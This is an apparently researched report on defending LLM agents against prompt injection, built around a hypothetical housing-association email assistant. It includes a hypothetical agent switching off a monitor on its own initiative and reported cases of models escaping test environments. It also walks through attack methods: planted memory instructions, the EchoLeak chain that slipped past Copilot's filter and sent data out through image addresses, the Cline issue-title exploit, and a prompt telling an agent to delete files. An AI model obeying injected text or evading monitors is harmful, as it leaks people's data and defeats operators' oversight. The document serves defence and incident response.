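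A heavier penalty excluded almost everything from untrusted sources. Accuracy recovered from 32% to 70% when most of that material was irrelevant, but fell to 4% when the correct answers came from untrusted sources. The housing association would be in the latter situation, since much of what its assistant needs to know about tenants comes from tenants. Karunanidhi proposes reserving a limited number of places for untrusted memories instead, but hasn't built this.

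A source label is also easy to lose. If an agent reads a stranger's web page and writes a summary, the application may record the summary as the agent's own work. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this laundering. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) proposes a rule that would limit it:

trust = min(trust in the source, trust in the content)

A memory can't be trusted more than its source, however confidently it is worded. The same limit applies to anything derived from the memory, much as labels carry over in CaMeL. The application's code, not the model, has to assign the label. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) follows this principle and adds a second check before the agent carries out a risky action.

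### What government agencies ask for

ASD's ACSC and its partners name memory as part of an agent's attack surface in their May 2026 guidance. They say an agent should "consider the trust level of data sources". But the practices they list under that heading, setting a clear hierarchy of instructions and supplying relevant background information, don't limit what an agent may save.

The agencies' most direct advice to vendors and deployers is to monitor "memory interactions", along with prompts, tool calls and decisions. A deployer can do this only if the product records each change to memory. The agencies also advise developers and vendors to keep earlier versions of an agent so they can return it to "known-good agent behaviours". They don't mention that going back to last month's version could leave a planted memory untouched if the vendor stores memories separately from the software.

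The NSA comes closest to addressing shared memory in its review of MCP. It warns that "long lived or overlapping context windows can leak, blend, or misalign across tasks", and that MCP servers often fail to keep tasks or data separate. None of its recommendations specifically addresses saved memories.

NCSC-IE leaves memory out of its risk assessment for Irish public bodies, and its entry on data poisoning covers only training data. It also describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers use a malicious email to collect private information from earlier chats, so attackers may also want to steal saved conversations. The European standard doesn't mention persistent memory either.

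According to *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, OWASP recommends tracking where each memory came from, and on this one point it goes further than these agencies. A deployer that wants a complete set of controls still has to work out most of them from how the attack operates.

### What the housing association should do

Researchers have concentrated on controls that an LLM or a scoring formula can apply. They have done much less on the simpler administrative ones.

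| Control | What the experiments tested | What the association could do |
|---|---|---|
| Record each memory's source | Source used to screen or rank memories, with mixed results | Require a source and date on every entry, including summaries |
| Block writes from untrusted input | Warnings and LLM screens, but not a complete block in code | Let only an officer's own request create a memory |
| Separate users | Not tested | Keep a separate store for each tenancy |
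| Make memories expire | *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) proposes trust that declines with age | Set an end date for temporary arrangements |
| Let users review memories | Not tested | Show officers each new entry and its source |
| Restore an earlier state | Not tested | Keep dated copies and a log of changes |

The most useful step is to keep important facts out of the assistant's memory. A tenant's address and need for large print belong in the tenancy record, where only staff can change them and the assistant can look them up whenever it writes a letter. If the sending tool accepts only the address in that record, a planted preference to copy letters elsewhere has no effect.

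The association could block all writes from email to whatever memory remains, but removing the model's "save" tool while it reads a tenant's message isn't enough if the application summarises the session afterwards. Pulipaka and colleagues note that some products do this with a separate program that runs after the conversation. That program would have to leave out the emails too. The block would make the assistant somewhat less convenient, because an officer would have to confirm a tenant's request before the assistant saved it.

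Separate stores limit the damage if a malicious instruction gets into memory. Giving each officer a separate store would stop a memory from passing between colleagues, but every officer reads strangers' mail, so one email could still affect the officer's letters to other tenants. A store for each tenancy would be safer, because an email from one tenant could affect only that tenant's letters, and no store would hold instructions about a whole estate. The application's code has to choose the store, since a malicious email could make a model choose the wrong one.

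Making memories expire is a weaker defense. The planted preference in the hypothetical attack caused harm after three weeks, so a 90-day limit would have come too late. Reducing trust in memories as they age has a further drawback, because a newly planted memory would start with more trust than an old, genuine note about large print.

Reviewing new memory entries could work if there is little to check, as with approving replies. An officer who sees three new entries a day, each with the email it came from, may well ask why a message about a tap led to a rule about letters. Reviewers also need to see the stored text rather than a summary written by the model, which could be wrong in the same way as the memory.

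The association can use dated copies to restore the memory to a point before the attack, but it would lose any genuine entries saved since. Staff can instead use the log of sources to find everything the assistant derived from the malicious email, including the later copies that Yang and colleagues observed, and remove only that.

An association that builds its own assistant can do all of this. One that buys an assistant should ask the vendor whether reading an email can ever create a memory, whether staff can see and delete every entry, and whether the store is shared. It can also test the first point by sending the inbox a harmless email asking the assistant to end all future letters with a particular phrase. If the phrase appears in a new session a week later, strangers can write to the assistant's memory, and the association should switch memory off and keep tenants' preferences in the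 tenancy records.

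## How does a deployer detect and respond to a successful injection?

A deployer will usually notice a successful injection only by its effects, because each action the model requests can look like ordinary work. To trace the cause, the deployer needs a log that connects every action to the text the model had read before it. The deployer also needs to decide in advance who can switch the assistant off. There is little public evidence on how often attackers succeed outside laboratories, and most of it concerns either attempted attacks or flaws that researchers found before any known attacker did.

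### How often attacks happen

A security company can scan web pages or email and count the texts that contain instructions for a model, but this count is a poor measure of harm. An assistant might never read a given text, the model might ignore the instructions, or a safeguard might block the resulting action.

For its February 2026 report on "AI Recommendation Poisoning", Microsoft examined links in email traffic over two months and found more than 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to make an assistant remember the company favourably. Many were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. The senders were ordinary businesses looking for customers. Microsoft counted attempts, not memories that an assistant had saved. It sells an assistant and the security software that looks for such prompts, so it has reasons to publicise the problem and to present it as manageable.

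*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. Apostol Vassilev, an expert on attacks against AI at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had predicted this in *Protect your prompts*, an undated article on the blog of the security vendor Tanium. He attributed the lack of an "avalanche of exploits" to the small number of agents in serious use, and expected attackers to exploit injection once organisations deployed agents widely.

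Scans of web pages and email also miss attacks that arrive another way, such as through a software update. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* describes a July 2025 update to Amazon Q, a coding assistant, that contained a prompt telling the agent to delete the user's files and shut down their cloud servers. Amazon issued a patch two days later and said the prompt had not affected any customer's resources.

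There is no good public count of successful attacks to compare with these attempts. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November report by the audit office of the US Congress, opens with two recent incidents in which criminals used AI as a tool rather than attacking someone else's AI. Experts GAO consulted called insufficient data sharing a key challenge for defenders. Some victims will also have nothing to share because they won't know they were attacked. For example, if the housing association's assistant copied one letter to a stranger, the association might never find out.

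### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's email, chats and documents. Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft and published the details in June 2025. The attack started with one email and did not require the victim to click anything.

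1. The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions for the model. The wording seemed to address a human reader and never mentioned AI or Copilot, which got it past Microsoft's injection filter.
2. The email waited in the inbox until the employee asked Copilot a question and the application searched for relevant material. To make a match likely, the attacker could write a long email with passages on subjects employees often ask about, such as taking leave.
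3. Copilot now had the email in its context window along with the organisation's private material. The instructions told the model to take the most sensitive information there and add it to the web address of an image.
4. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites from its answers. It missed a less common way of writing them, in which the address appears separately from the link.
5. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. It could load images only from approved addresses, but these included Microsoft services that would fetch another address on request. One of them passed the stolen information on to the attacker's server.

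Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that no customer had been affected. EchoLeak showed that an attack on a widely used product could work, but no one is known to have used it to steal data.

A deployer could have done little about the filter or the links, which belonged to Microsoft. It could have limited the damage by restricting which files Copilot searched and, where the settings allowed, excluding external email from those searches. Detection would have been hard. The browser contacted a Microsoft address, as it routinely does, and the connection to the attacker came from Microsoft's server, so the organisation's firewall had nothing suspicious to record. A log of Copilot's full answers would have contained the unusual image address, but someone would have had to look for it.

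### The Cline incident

One of the best-documented cases of 2026 ended in an attack. The developers of Cline, a coding assistant, had set up an agent running on Anthropic's Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, the report's title went into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found that a title could make the sorting agent install an attacker's software. It had no access to the credentials for releasing new versions of Cline, but it shared a store of temporary files with the automated release job, which did. An attacker could therefore plant files there for the release job to run. Khan reported this in January, received no reply, and published it on 9 February. Cline's developers removed the agent's workflow the same day.

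By then someone else had used the method to obtain a release credential. Cline's developers tried to revoke the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February the attacker used the credential that still worked to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. People downloaded this version roughly 4,000 times in the eight hours or so that it was available.

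OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the harm was probably small, but the attacker could have chosen something worse. Fixing the vulnerability did not disable a credential that had already leaked. If Cline's developers had tested each old credential after revoking it, they would have found that one still worked, eight days before the attacker used it.

### What to log

David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including all of the model's inputs and outputs. To recognize suspicious activity, the deployer has to know what normal use looks like and what an attacker would want.

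Suppose the email about the dripping tap succeeds, and the housing association has only a basic log of the assistant's actions:

```
09:14:02  inbox-assistant  look_up_tenancy  block="Elm Court"         OK
09:14:05  inbox-assistant  send_email       to="records@example.net"  OK
```

Both entries look legitimate, which delays detection, as in the purchasing agent scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners. The log is far more useful if it also records that the officer asked only for a summary of the morning's mail, which emails were in the context window, and that the recipient's address came from one of those emails.

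| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The model's full input and output | The injected text, and whether the model's answer contained a hidden link or left something out |
| Each tool call, with its inputs and result | Which records left the organisation, and where they went |
| Failed and blocked calls | An attacker still working out what the assistant can do |
| Each change to memory, with its source | An instruction waiting for a later session |
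| Changes to logins and permissions | An agent that has gained access it did not have last week |
| The version of the model and of its standing instructions | Whether an update made an old attack work |

Failed calls matter because, as David C points out, an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. The attacker might first try to call a tool that doesn't exist, then the right tool with the wrong inputs. If the association investigates the first failure, it may be able to block the sender before the third email. Monitoring failed calls won't catch someone who has already practised on their own copy of the product.

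Limits enforced by ordinary code produce the same kind of warning. If the lookup tool opens only the sender's own record, a request for all of Elm Court fails, and a genuine email about a tap would almost never cause such a request. The association should have somebody look at blocked calls promptly, even though the limit held. ASD's ACSC and its partners similarly recommend giving priority to cases where a guardrail was triggered or a human reviewer refused an action.

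The agent must not be able to alter the evidence. The agencies advise running agents where they cannot write to the logs, and requiring human approval for any request to delete log records. Logging everything also creates a second copy of the tenants' private details, including addresses that a violent former partner must not learn. The association would have to restrict who can read the log and decide how long to keep it.

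### Why nobody reads the logs

The agencies ask vendors and deployers to monitor what an agent does and decides in real time, use software that raises an alert or pauses the agent when its behaviour is unusual, and run regular audits that combine human review with automated analysis. They also recommend several independent monitoring systems, so that their records can be checked against each other, and alerts when an agent's actions don't match its stated intentions.

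The agencies acknowledge that agents produce very large logs that are often "repetitive, loosely structured, or superfluous to effective oversight", and that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Tools may also do some work that the agent's monitoring doesn't cover. The agencies suggest storage-efficient logging, but that helps more with storing the logs than with understanding them.

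The leading AI companies have the same problem. In October 2026, Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that Chris Painter, the president of METR, which tests AI models, had told Congress that these companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during testing because there was so much data. A landlord with a small IT team is unlikely to read more than they do.

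General anomaly detection is also likely to bury a real attack under false alarms. Suppose the assistant makes 600 tool calls a day, or 18,000 in a month, and an attacker causes two of them. A detector that catches both, but also flags 1% of the ordinary calls, raises about 182 alerts, and the share that are real is

2 ÷ (2 + 0.01 × 17,998) ≈ 1.1%.

Staff who have dismissed ninety false alarms will probably dismiss the next one too.

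The association would do better to start with a few narrow rules based on the harm it most fears. It could raise an alert whenever the assistant sends mail to an address that isn't in the tenancy records, or opens more than five tenancies in a session where the officer asked only for a summary. Ordinary work should rarely trigger these alerts, and an officer can understand at once why they matter. The rules will miss attacks nobody foresaw, so the association still needs the full log to investigate afterwards.

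The log contains the malicious email, so if the association uses a second LLM to search the log, the text that fooled the assistant could also instruct that model to report nothing unusual. The second model should have no tools, and its output shouldn't be able to cancel an alert from an ordinary rule.

### A response, step by step

ASD's ACSC and its partners tell vendors and deployers to develop and test procedures to "detect, contain and recover from agent compromise". But organisations are deploying AI systems faster than they are updating their response plans, according to the abstract of a talk at a NIST workshop in May (NIST, 2026). The speaker, Saul (2026), runs the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with security incidents.

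Saul recommends preparing by listing every identity and key the system uses, mapping where its data goes, and writing down how it can fail. He also suggests a decision tree that shows what the organisation can isolate without halting its work, and the consequences of doing nothing. At the housing association, someone still has to read the inbox when the assistant is off, because a tenant may be reporting a gas leak. The tree might therefore start by naming the person who takes over the inbox.

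An alert at 9:20 shows that the assistant opened 84 tenancies and sent an email outside the organisation. Whoever is on duty should be able to switch off the assistant's tools immediately, without waiting for a manager or the vendor's support line. Closing the officer's session isn't enough, because the email containing the injection is still in the shared inbox and would set off the attack again when the next colleague asked for a summary.

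The association should revoke all the assistant's credentials, which include logins for the tenancy records and the mail server and perhaps a token for the repairs contractor's booking server. It should cancel each one at the service that issued it, because deleting it from the assistant's settings leaves any stolen copy working. Then, with Cline in mind, it should try the old credentials to make sure they fail. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) recommends keeping an inventory of the data, systems and tools that AI can reach. Without one, staff would have to remember during an emergency which credentials to cancel.

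To preserve the evidence, the association should move the email somewhere the assistant can't read, with its technical headers intact, rather than delete it. It should also save the log, the full context window and a copy of the assistant's memory. It can't count on recreating these later because, as the agencies note, an agent may act differently even when two prompts look identical. If the vendor holds the records, the association should ask it on the first day to keep them, in case it routinely deletes them.

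Staff can reinstate a cancelled repair or correct a phone number, but they can't recall the email with the 84 records. They should search the log for every session that had the malicious email in its context window, since several officers may have opened it. They should also check whether the assistant forwarded the malicious text to anyone else. Finally, they have to remove any planted memory and the entries derived from it.

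A few of the 84 households may be in physical danger, and the association should phone them that morning, before it knows exactly what happened. An officer should take the phone numbers from the tenancy records after checking that the assistant hasn't changed them, and should not use the assistant to write or send the warning. The association should also tell the other households that a stranger may have their bank details, and alert the vendor, because the same email may work on its other customers. Legal deadlines for reporting may also apply.

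Before restarting the assistant, the association or its vendor should send the original email to an isolated copy many times. Even if the injection fails a hundred times, its success rate could still be about 3%, so the association shouldn't restart the assistant on that evidence alone. A new limit in the lookup or sending code would be a better reason to restart it. If the cause remains unclear, the association can restart the assistant without its tools, so that it can only summarise.

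### The October 2026 key practices

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which seems from its title to cover all this. It sets out ten voluntary practices, grouped under preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. It uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, which Johnson says is now the government's preferred term for AI.

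Johnson reports that it followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They add that the practices "may also apply to deployers" of such agents, but an assistant that answers tenants' mail barely fits that description, if at all.

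The agencies' definition of an *SI control incident* excludes most prompt injections. It covers events in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. A footnote gives prompt injection as an example of an instruction, so the agencies do not treat actions that result from it as the primary cause of a control incident. Under this definition, the housing association's assistant is acting on instructions when the hidden lines make it send out 84 records.

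The distinction is reasonable for the agencies' purpose, because an agent that breaks its limits unprompted needs a different remedy from one that a stranger has fooled. But a deployer can't apply it at 9:20 in the morning, when the log shows a lookup and an email and staff may need days to establish whether the tenant's message caused them. An incident can also be both. If the hidden lines asked only for the records, and the agent switched off a monitor on its own initiative to get them, switching off the monitor might still count as a control incident. The association should therefore respond to both kinds of incident in the same way and classify them afterwards.

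Much of the advice applies to both. The agencies recommend limiting agents' network access to an approved list where possible, building ways to block or terminate agents quickly, and running drills. They also advise organisations to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work, which the association would need to do after an injection. According to Johnson, they call for executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart.

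Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". The practices do include coordinating with affected parties and setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. The reporting channel would be worth copying, since a tenant who receives somebody else's letter may notice an attack before the association does. But the practices are voluntary, and a victim can't make a company follow them.

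### Which guidance covers injection instead

A footnote in the key practices distinguishes a control incident, where the AI system is the source, from a *cybersecurity incident*, where a system or information is the target. The definition of a cybersecurity incident comes from American law and SP 800-61r3, NIST's general guide to incident response. It includes any event that, without legal authority, puts data or a computer system at risk of exposure, tampering or loss of service. An injection that sends out tenancy records clearly fits this definition.

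*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), NIST slides from the May workshop, also separates attacks on an AI system from harm caused by its misuse or malfunction, and lists prompt injection as the first example of an attack. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) explains that SP 800-61r3 is for every organisation's incident response team, so it suits a deployer better than the October practices do. But SP 800-61r3 does not assume that the defending organisation uses AI, so a team following it would have to work out for itself that it needs to save the context window or inspect the assistant's memory.

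Industry groups have written more specific guides. OWASP (2025) covers how to detect, contain and recover from attacks on AI systems, their supply chains and outside model providers. Attacks on providers matter to a deployer whose assistant depends on another company's model. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) follows SP 800-61r3 and covers the separate responsibilities of providers and consumers.

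NIST intends to fill some of the gap. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a NIST bulletin from 2 November, lists updating SP 800-61 and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work. A week later NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments open until 18 December. Until NIST updates SP 800-61, a deployer and its vendor have to agree who switches the assistant off, who keeps the evidence and who calls the tenants.

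## Who may accept the remaining risk, and who bears the loss?

A deployer can accept the risk that remains after its safeguards, but some of the loss may fall on people who never agreed to it, such as the housing association's tenants. Government guidance on when to accept the risk is voluntary. Data protection law gives people some protection in the EU and the UK, and from 9 December 2026 new EU rules should make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective software. There seems to be no public ruling yet on who pays when a prompt injection succeeds.

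### What accepting a risk means

An organisation can avoid a risk, reduce it, pass some of the cost to someone else through insurance or a contract, or accept it. Accepting a risk means that a named *risk owner* decides, on record, that what remains is tolerable. If nobody makes this decision, the organisation still runs the risk, but without having considered it. The owner needs the authority to switch the system off and has to answer for the result.

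David C wants "those owning the risk" to know that some of it will always remain. The UK government also warns in its Code that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after an organisation applies controls.

NCSC-IE asks whether each project has "a nominated accountable owner". In its example of a browser-based assistant, the department's IT steering committee signs off on the project. In its public chatbot example, a group that includes the chief information officer, the head of IT security and the data protection officer gives approval. A committee has more expertise than one person, but the association should still name one person as the owner, because each committee member can assume that another is monitoring the risk.

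The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how providers of the most capable general-purpose models should divide four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A landlord doesn't need four separate roles, but it could at least have one person accept the risk and another check that the safeguards work.

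The association's record might say:

> Until 30 June 2027, the director of housing accepts the risk that a prompt injection will make the email assistant produce a false summary. The assistant can read the inbox and the tenancy records but cannot send or change anything. The director will review this decision immediately if the vendor changes the model, anyone connects a new tool, or an injection succeeds.

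This entry covers one kind of harm in one design, so nobody can cite it as permission to let the assistant send mail. It has an end date because models and attacks change quickly.

### When an LLM is the wrong choice

David C writes that a system "may not be a good use case for LLMs" if its security can't tolerate the remaining risk. An organisation can apply this test by assuming that an injection has succeeded and asking whether it could accept the result. The association could probably accept a poor summary of a noise complaint, but it couldn't accept sending a woman's new address to a violent former partner.

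ASD's ACSC and its partners are stricter. They say organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give it broad access, especially to sensitive data. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent. A web form for reporting repairs, processed by ordinary code, might replace much of the mail the association wants the assistant to handle.

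Better safeguards can make a use acceptable under David C's test, but under the joint rule a sensitive task remains unsuitable for an agent regardless of the safeguards. The agencies don't define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive", but an assistant that looks up bank details and confidential addresses is very unlikely to qualify. A version that only summarises the inbox may not count as an agent, though the mail will often be sensitive.

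The rule is also hard to reconcile with the agencies' other advice. They want a person to approve every high-impact action, but an agent confined to low-risk tasks would take no such actions. They may mean the rule as a starting point, since they conclude that organisations should deploy agents gradually, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks". They want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature, but they don't say how to tell when that has happened.

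### The housing association's decision in numbers

Suppose the association is choosing between three designs:

- With *full access*, the assistant reads the mail, looks up any tenancy and sends replies by itself.
- With *approval*, it does the same, but an officer has to approve each reply.
- With *read-only* access, it summarises mail and answers officers' questions about it. It can't send anything, and the application doesn't load images or links that could carry data out.

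All the following inputs are invented. The association receives 50 malicious emails a year, and the model follows the instructions in 0.5% of them. A leak of tenancy records costs £400,000, including compensation and moving families who are in danger. A false summary costs £20,000 on average. An officer whose approval is required lets through 20% of harmful replies. The attacker tries to cause a leak if the design allows one, and a false summary otherwise.

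The expected loss per year is

*n* × *p* × *a* × *H*,

where *n* is the number of malicious emails, *p* is the chance that the model obeys one, *a* is the chance that the harmful result then gets past any approval, and *H* is the cost of the harm.

The assistant also saves officers three minutes per email with full access, two with approval and one with read-only access. The inbox receives 75,000 genuine emails a year and an officer's time costs £20 an hour, so each minute saved per email is worth £25,000 a year.

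| | Full access | Approval | Read-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails the model obeys per year | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of those that cause harm | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Cost each time | £400,000 | £400,000 | £20,000 |
| Expected loss per year | £100,000 | £20,000 | £5,000 |
| Value of time saved per year | £75,000 | £50,000 | £25,000 |
| Net benefit per year | −£25,000 | £30,000 | £20,000 |
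| Chance of at least one harmful attack in five years | 71% | 22% | 71% |

Approval is slightly better than read-only access, and full access costs more than it saves. The association might not learn this from experience, because even with full access it would have a 47% chance of going three years without a leak. If that happened, its managers would probably have concluded by then that the assistant was safe.

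### How much depends on guesses

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Value used | Basis | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails per year | 50 | A guess, since there is no good public count | Full access wins at 15 or fewer, read-only at 84 or more |
| Chance that the model obeys | 0.5% | The lowest rate in the 2026 public competition, on different tasks | Full access wins below 0.16%, read-only above 0.83% |
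| Chance that an officer approves a harmful reply | 20% | A guess | Read-only wins above 30% |
| Cost of a leak | £400,000 | A guess that the association could improve by going through its records | Full access wins below £125,000, read-only above £600,000 |
| Cost of a false summary | £20,000 | A guess | Nothing, because approval would win even if false summaries were harmless |
| Time saved with approval | 2 minutes | The association could measure this in a trial | Read-only wins below 1.6 minutes |

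The 20% figure is probably too optimistic. In Anthropic's experiment on approval requests, about 86% of developers failed to refuse a dangerous command. If the association's officers did no better, approval would lose the association a net £36,400 a year, so it should choose read-only access.

The first two inputs matter only through their product, which is the number of times a year the model follows instructions in a malicious email. Full access is best if this happens less than once in about 13 years, approval if it happens between that often and once in 2.4 years, and read-only access if it happens between once in 2.4 years and about once in ten months. If it happens more often, the association would do better without the assistant. Nobody can say with any confidence which of these ranges the association falls in. The range for approval spans a factor of about five, whereas success rates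 in the 2026 competition differed between models by a factor of 17.

The association has more control over the cost of a leak. If its lookup tool opened only the sender's own record, and a leak then cost £10,000, the assistant could send replies without approval at an expected loss of £2,500 a year, for a net benefit of £72,500. This is much better than any of the three original designs, and still would be if the model followed an attacker's instructions ten times as often. The association should therefore spend more effort on limiting what an attack can reach than on estimating how often one will succeed.

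But the association should never accept some harms, even if the average loss looks acceptable. A false summary would cost £20,000 on average if 99 in every 100 cost nothing and the hundredth, which left out a gas leak, cost £2 million. Likewise, leaking one record may cost little on average, but one of those records contains the woman's new address. The association can deny the assistant access to such records and have an officer answer those tenants personally. It could also use ordinary code to send any email that mentions gas straight to an officer, regardless of the assistant's summary.

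### Most people don't follow the low-risk rule

The joint rule is far stricter than common practice. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for tasks such as sending emails and booking travel. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that users can also connect their financial accounts through Plaid and receive advice on their balances and investments. According to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, major American banks have detected customers' agents inside their accounts. Often the customer had given the agent a username and password, which breaks the bank's terms of service.

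The popularity of these agents is weak evidence that they are safe, because a victim may not notice an injection, and most users have probably never received one. An organisation that refuses to let an assistant near its inbox may therefore be less overcautious than it looks. Companies that would have to deal with the losses are more careful. JPMorgan Chase blocks outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them, and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called them "just too risky".

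Someone who connects Muse to a bank account is mostly risking their own money, while the association would be risking other people's addresses. The agencies wrote their rule for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, whose mistakes are more likely to hurt outsiders.

Still, the rule is too blunt to help the association much. The German bank Scalable Capital lets customers place trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but customers have to approve the trades, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. Trading someone's savings isn't a low-risk task, yet these limits rule out the worst thefts. Such limits count in a deployer's favor under David C's test, so deployers are more likely to follow that test in practice.

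### Accepting a risk for people who never agreed

The association would accept the risk, but the tenants would suffer much of the harm. The £400,000 cost of a leak in the example includes everyone's losses. Suppose three-quarters of the cost of any harm falls on tenants, and the association counts only its own quarter:

| | Full access | Approval | Read-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit, counting everyone's losses | −£25,000 | £30,000 | £20,000 |
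| Net benefit, counting only the association's losses | £50,000 | £45,000 | £23,750 |

Full access now looks best, although the assistant is as dangerous as before. A risk owner who considers only the association's budget could make this mistake in good faith.

The association might reply that every organisation imposes some risk on the people it serves. An officer can also post a letter to the wrong address, and an assistant that made fewer such mistakes could leave tenants better off. Asking each tenant for consent would achieve little, since someone with a broken boiler can't realistically refuse.

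That is a good reason to compare the assistant with the officers it helps, but the comparison should include the size of mistakes as well as their number. An officer's misaddressed letter usually exposes one household, while one malicious email could expose a whole block. The association should count tenants' losses in full, tell tenants about the assistant, and let anyone in danger deal only with a person. It could also put the decision to a tenants' panel, whose members have more reason than the director to worry about a leak.

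Data protection law limits the risk the association can accept on tenants' behalf. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it, an organisation must carry out an impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. If the assessment shows that a high risk would remain, the director can't accept it alone, and the organisation must consult the regulator before using the data.

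Negligence law may give tenants less help, because a claim normally requires showing that someone failed to take reasonable care. If the association did everything it reasonably could and an injection still succeeded, a tenant might have no claim and would bear the loss herself. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework when reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. The usual alternative is strict liability, under which the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault.

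### Does accepting the risk excuse vendors?

A risk is residual only after the vendor and the deployer have applied their safeguards. If experts agree that prompt injection can't be fully fixed, a vendor may claim too early that there is nothing more to do and leave its customers to accept whatever risk remains. The rates of 0.5% and 8.5% in the same competition show how much the result depends on the developer. A vendor whose only login covers every tenancy also has safeguards left to apply.

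David C fears a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused if companies build LLMs into most applications without planning for prompt injection, so he clearly doesn't intend to excuse anyone. Unlike with SQL injection, vendors have no complete fix to adopt, but pressure could still lead them to offer logins with narrower access, safer default settings and better logs.

Deployers can apply some of that pressure themselves. If the association's acceptance of the risk expires every six months, the director can ask before each renewal what the vendor has improved. But a small landlord has little bargaining power, and a vendor with thousands of small customers may never have a strong reason to improve unless it has to pay for some of the harm.

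### What is binding and what isn't

None of the official guidance on prompt injection, including the UK government's voluntary Code, binds the association. NCSC-IE calls its guidelines "advisory rather than mandatory" and says they don't represent "risk acceptance", so a public body can't claim that NCSC-IE accepted the risk for it. ASD's ACSC and its partners say their guidance isn't legal advice, and they accept no liability for losses from relying on it.

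A court might still use voluntary guidance to decide what a careful organisation would have done. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy advises companies that deploy autonomous systems to document their risk controls, because jurors may see unexpected AI behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. A signed risk acceptance is useful evidence that the association thought about the problem, but it also proves that it knew about the problem. That is hardly a reason to avoid writing one, since the danger is already public knowledge.

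**Data protection.** The UK GDPR is probably the most important binding law for the English housing association. It requires organisations to protect personal data with appropriate security, and emailing tenancy records to a stranger is a data breach whether or not an AI model wrote the email. The association has the main responsibility because it decides why and how to use the data. A vendor that handles the data on its behalf also has duties, including telling the association about a breach without undue delay. Tenants can claim compensation, including for distress, and fines can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

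**Reporting deadlines.** NCSC-IE advises public bodies to work out in advance which notifications an AI incident may require. Three sets of rules have fixed deadlines:

| Law | Who has to report | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK GDPR | The organisation that decides why and how to use the data, usually the deployer | To the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. To the people affected without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
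| NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of important services | Organisations in listed sectors such as energy, health and public administration, mostly medium-sized or large | For significant incidents, an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that |
| Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products | Manufacturers | An early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report within 14 days of a fix being available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident |

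If the association learned at 9:20 on a Monday that the assistant had sent out 84 households' records, it would have until 9:20 on Thursday to report to the UK regulator. It wouldn't need to know by then how the injection worked, because it could supply details later. The EU's deadline may change, since a general "Digital Omnibus" that would amend the GDPR was still awaiting final approval in July 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues.

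The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page says the Act's reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. They also apply to products already on the market, but most of the Act's other obligations don't start until 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The Commission places the reporting duty on manufacturers, so a landlord that only uses a product doesn't have it, although NCSC-IE's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page tells "all entities" to report.

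It is less clear how these duties apply to prompt injection. TechTarget notes that severe incidents include events that compromise sensitive data, and a leak of tenancy records would seem to fit. But if almost any LLM application has some weakness to injection, a vendor may argue that another successful attack by email reveals a known property of the technology rather than an "actively exploited vulnerability". An assistant that customers use only through a website may also fall outside the Act, which mainly covers products such as devices and installed software, and the online services they need to work.

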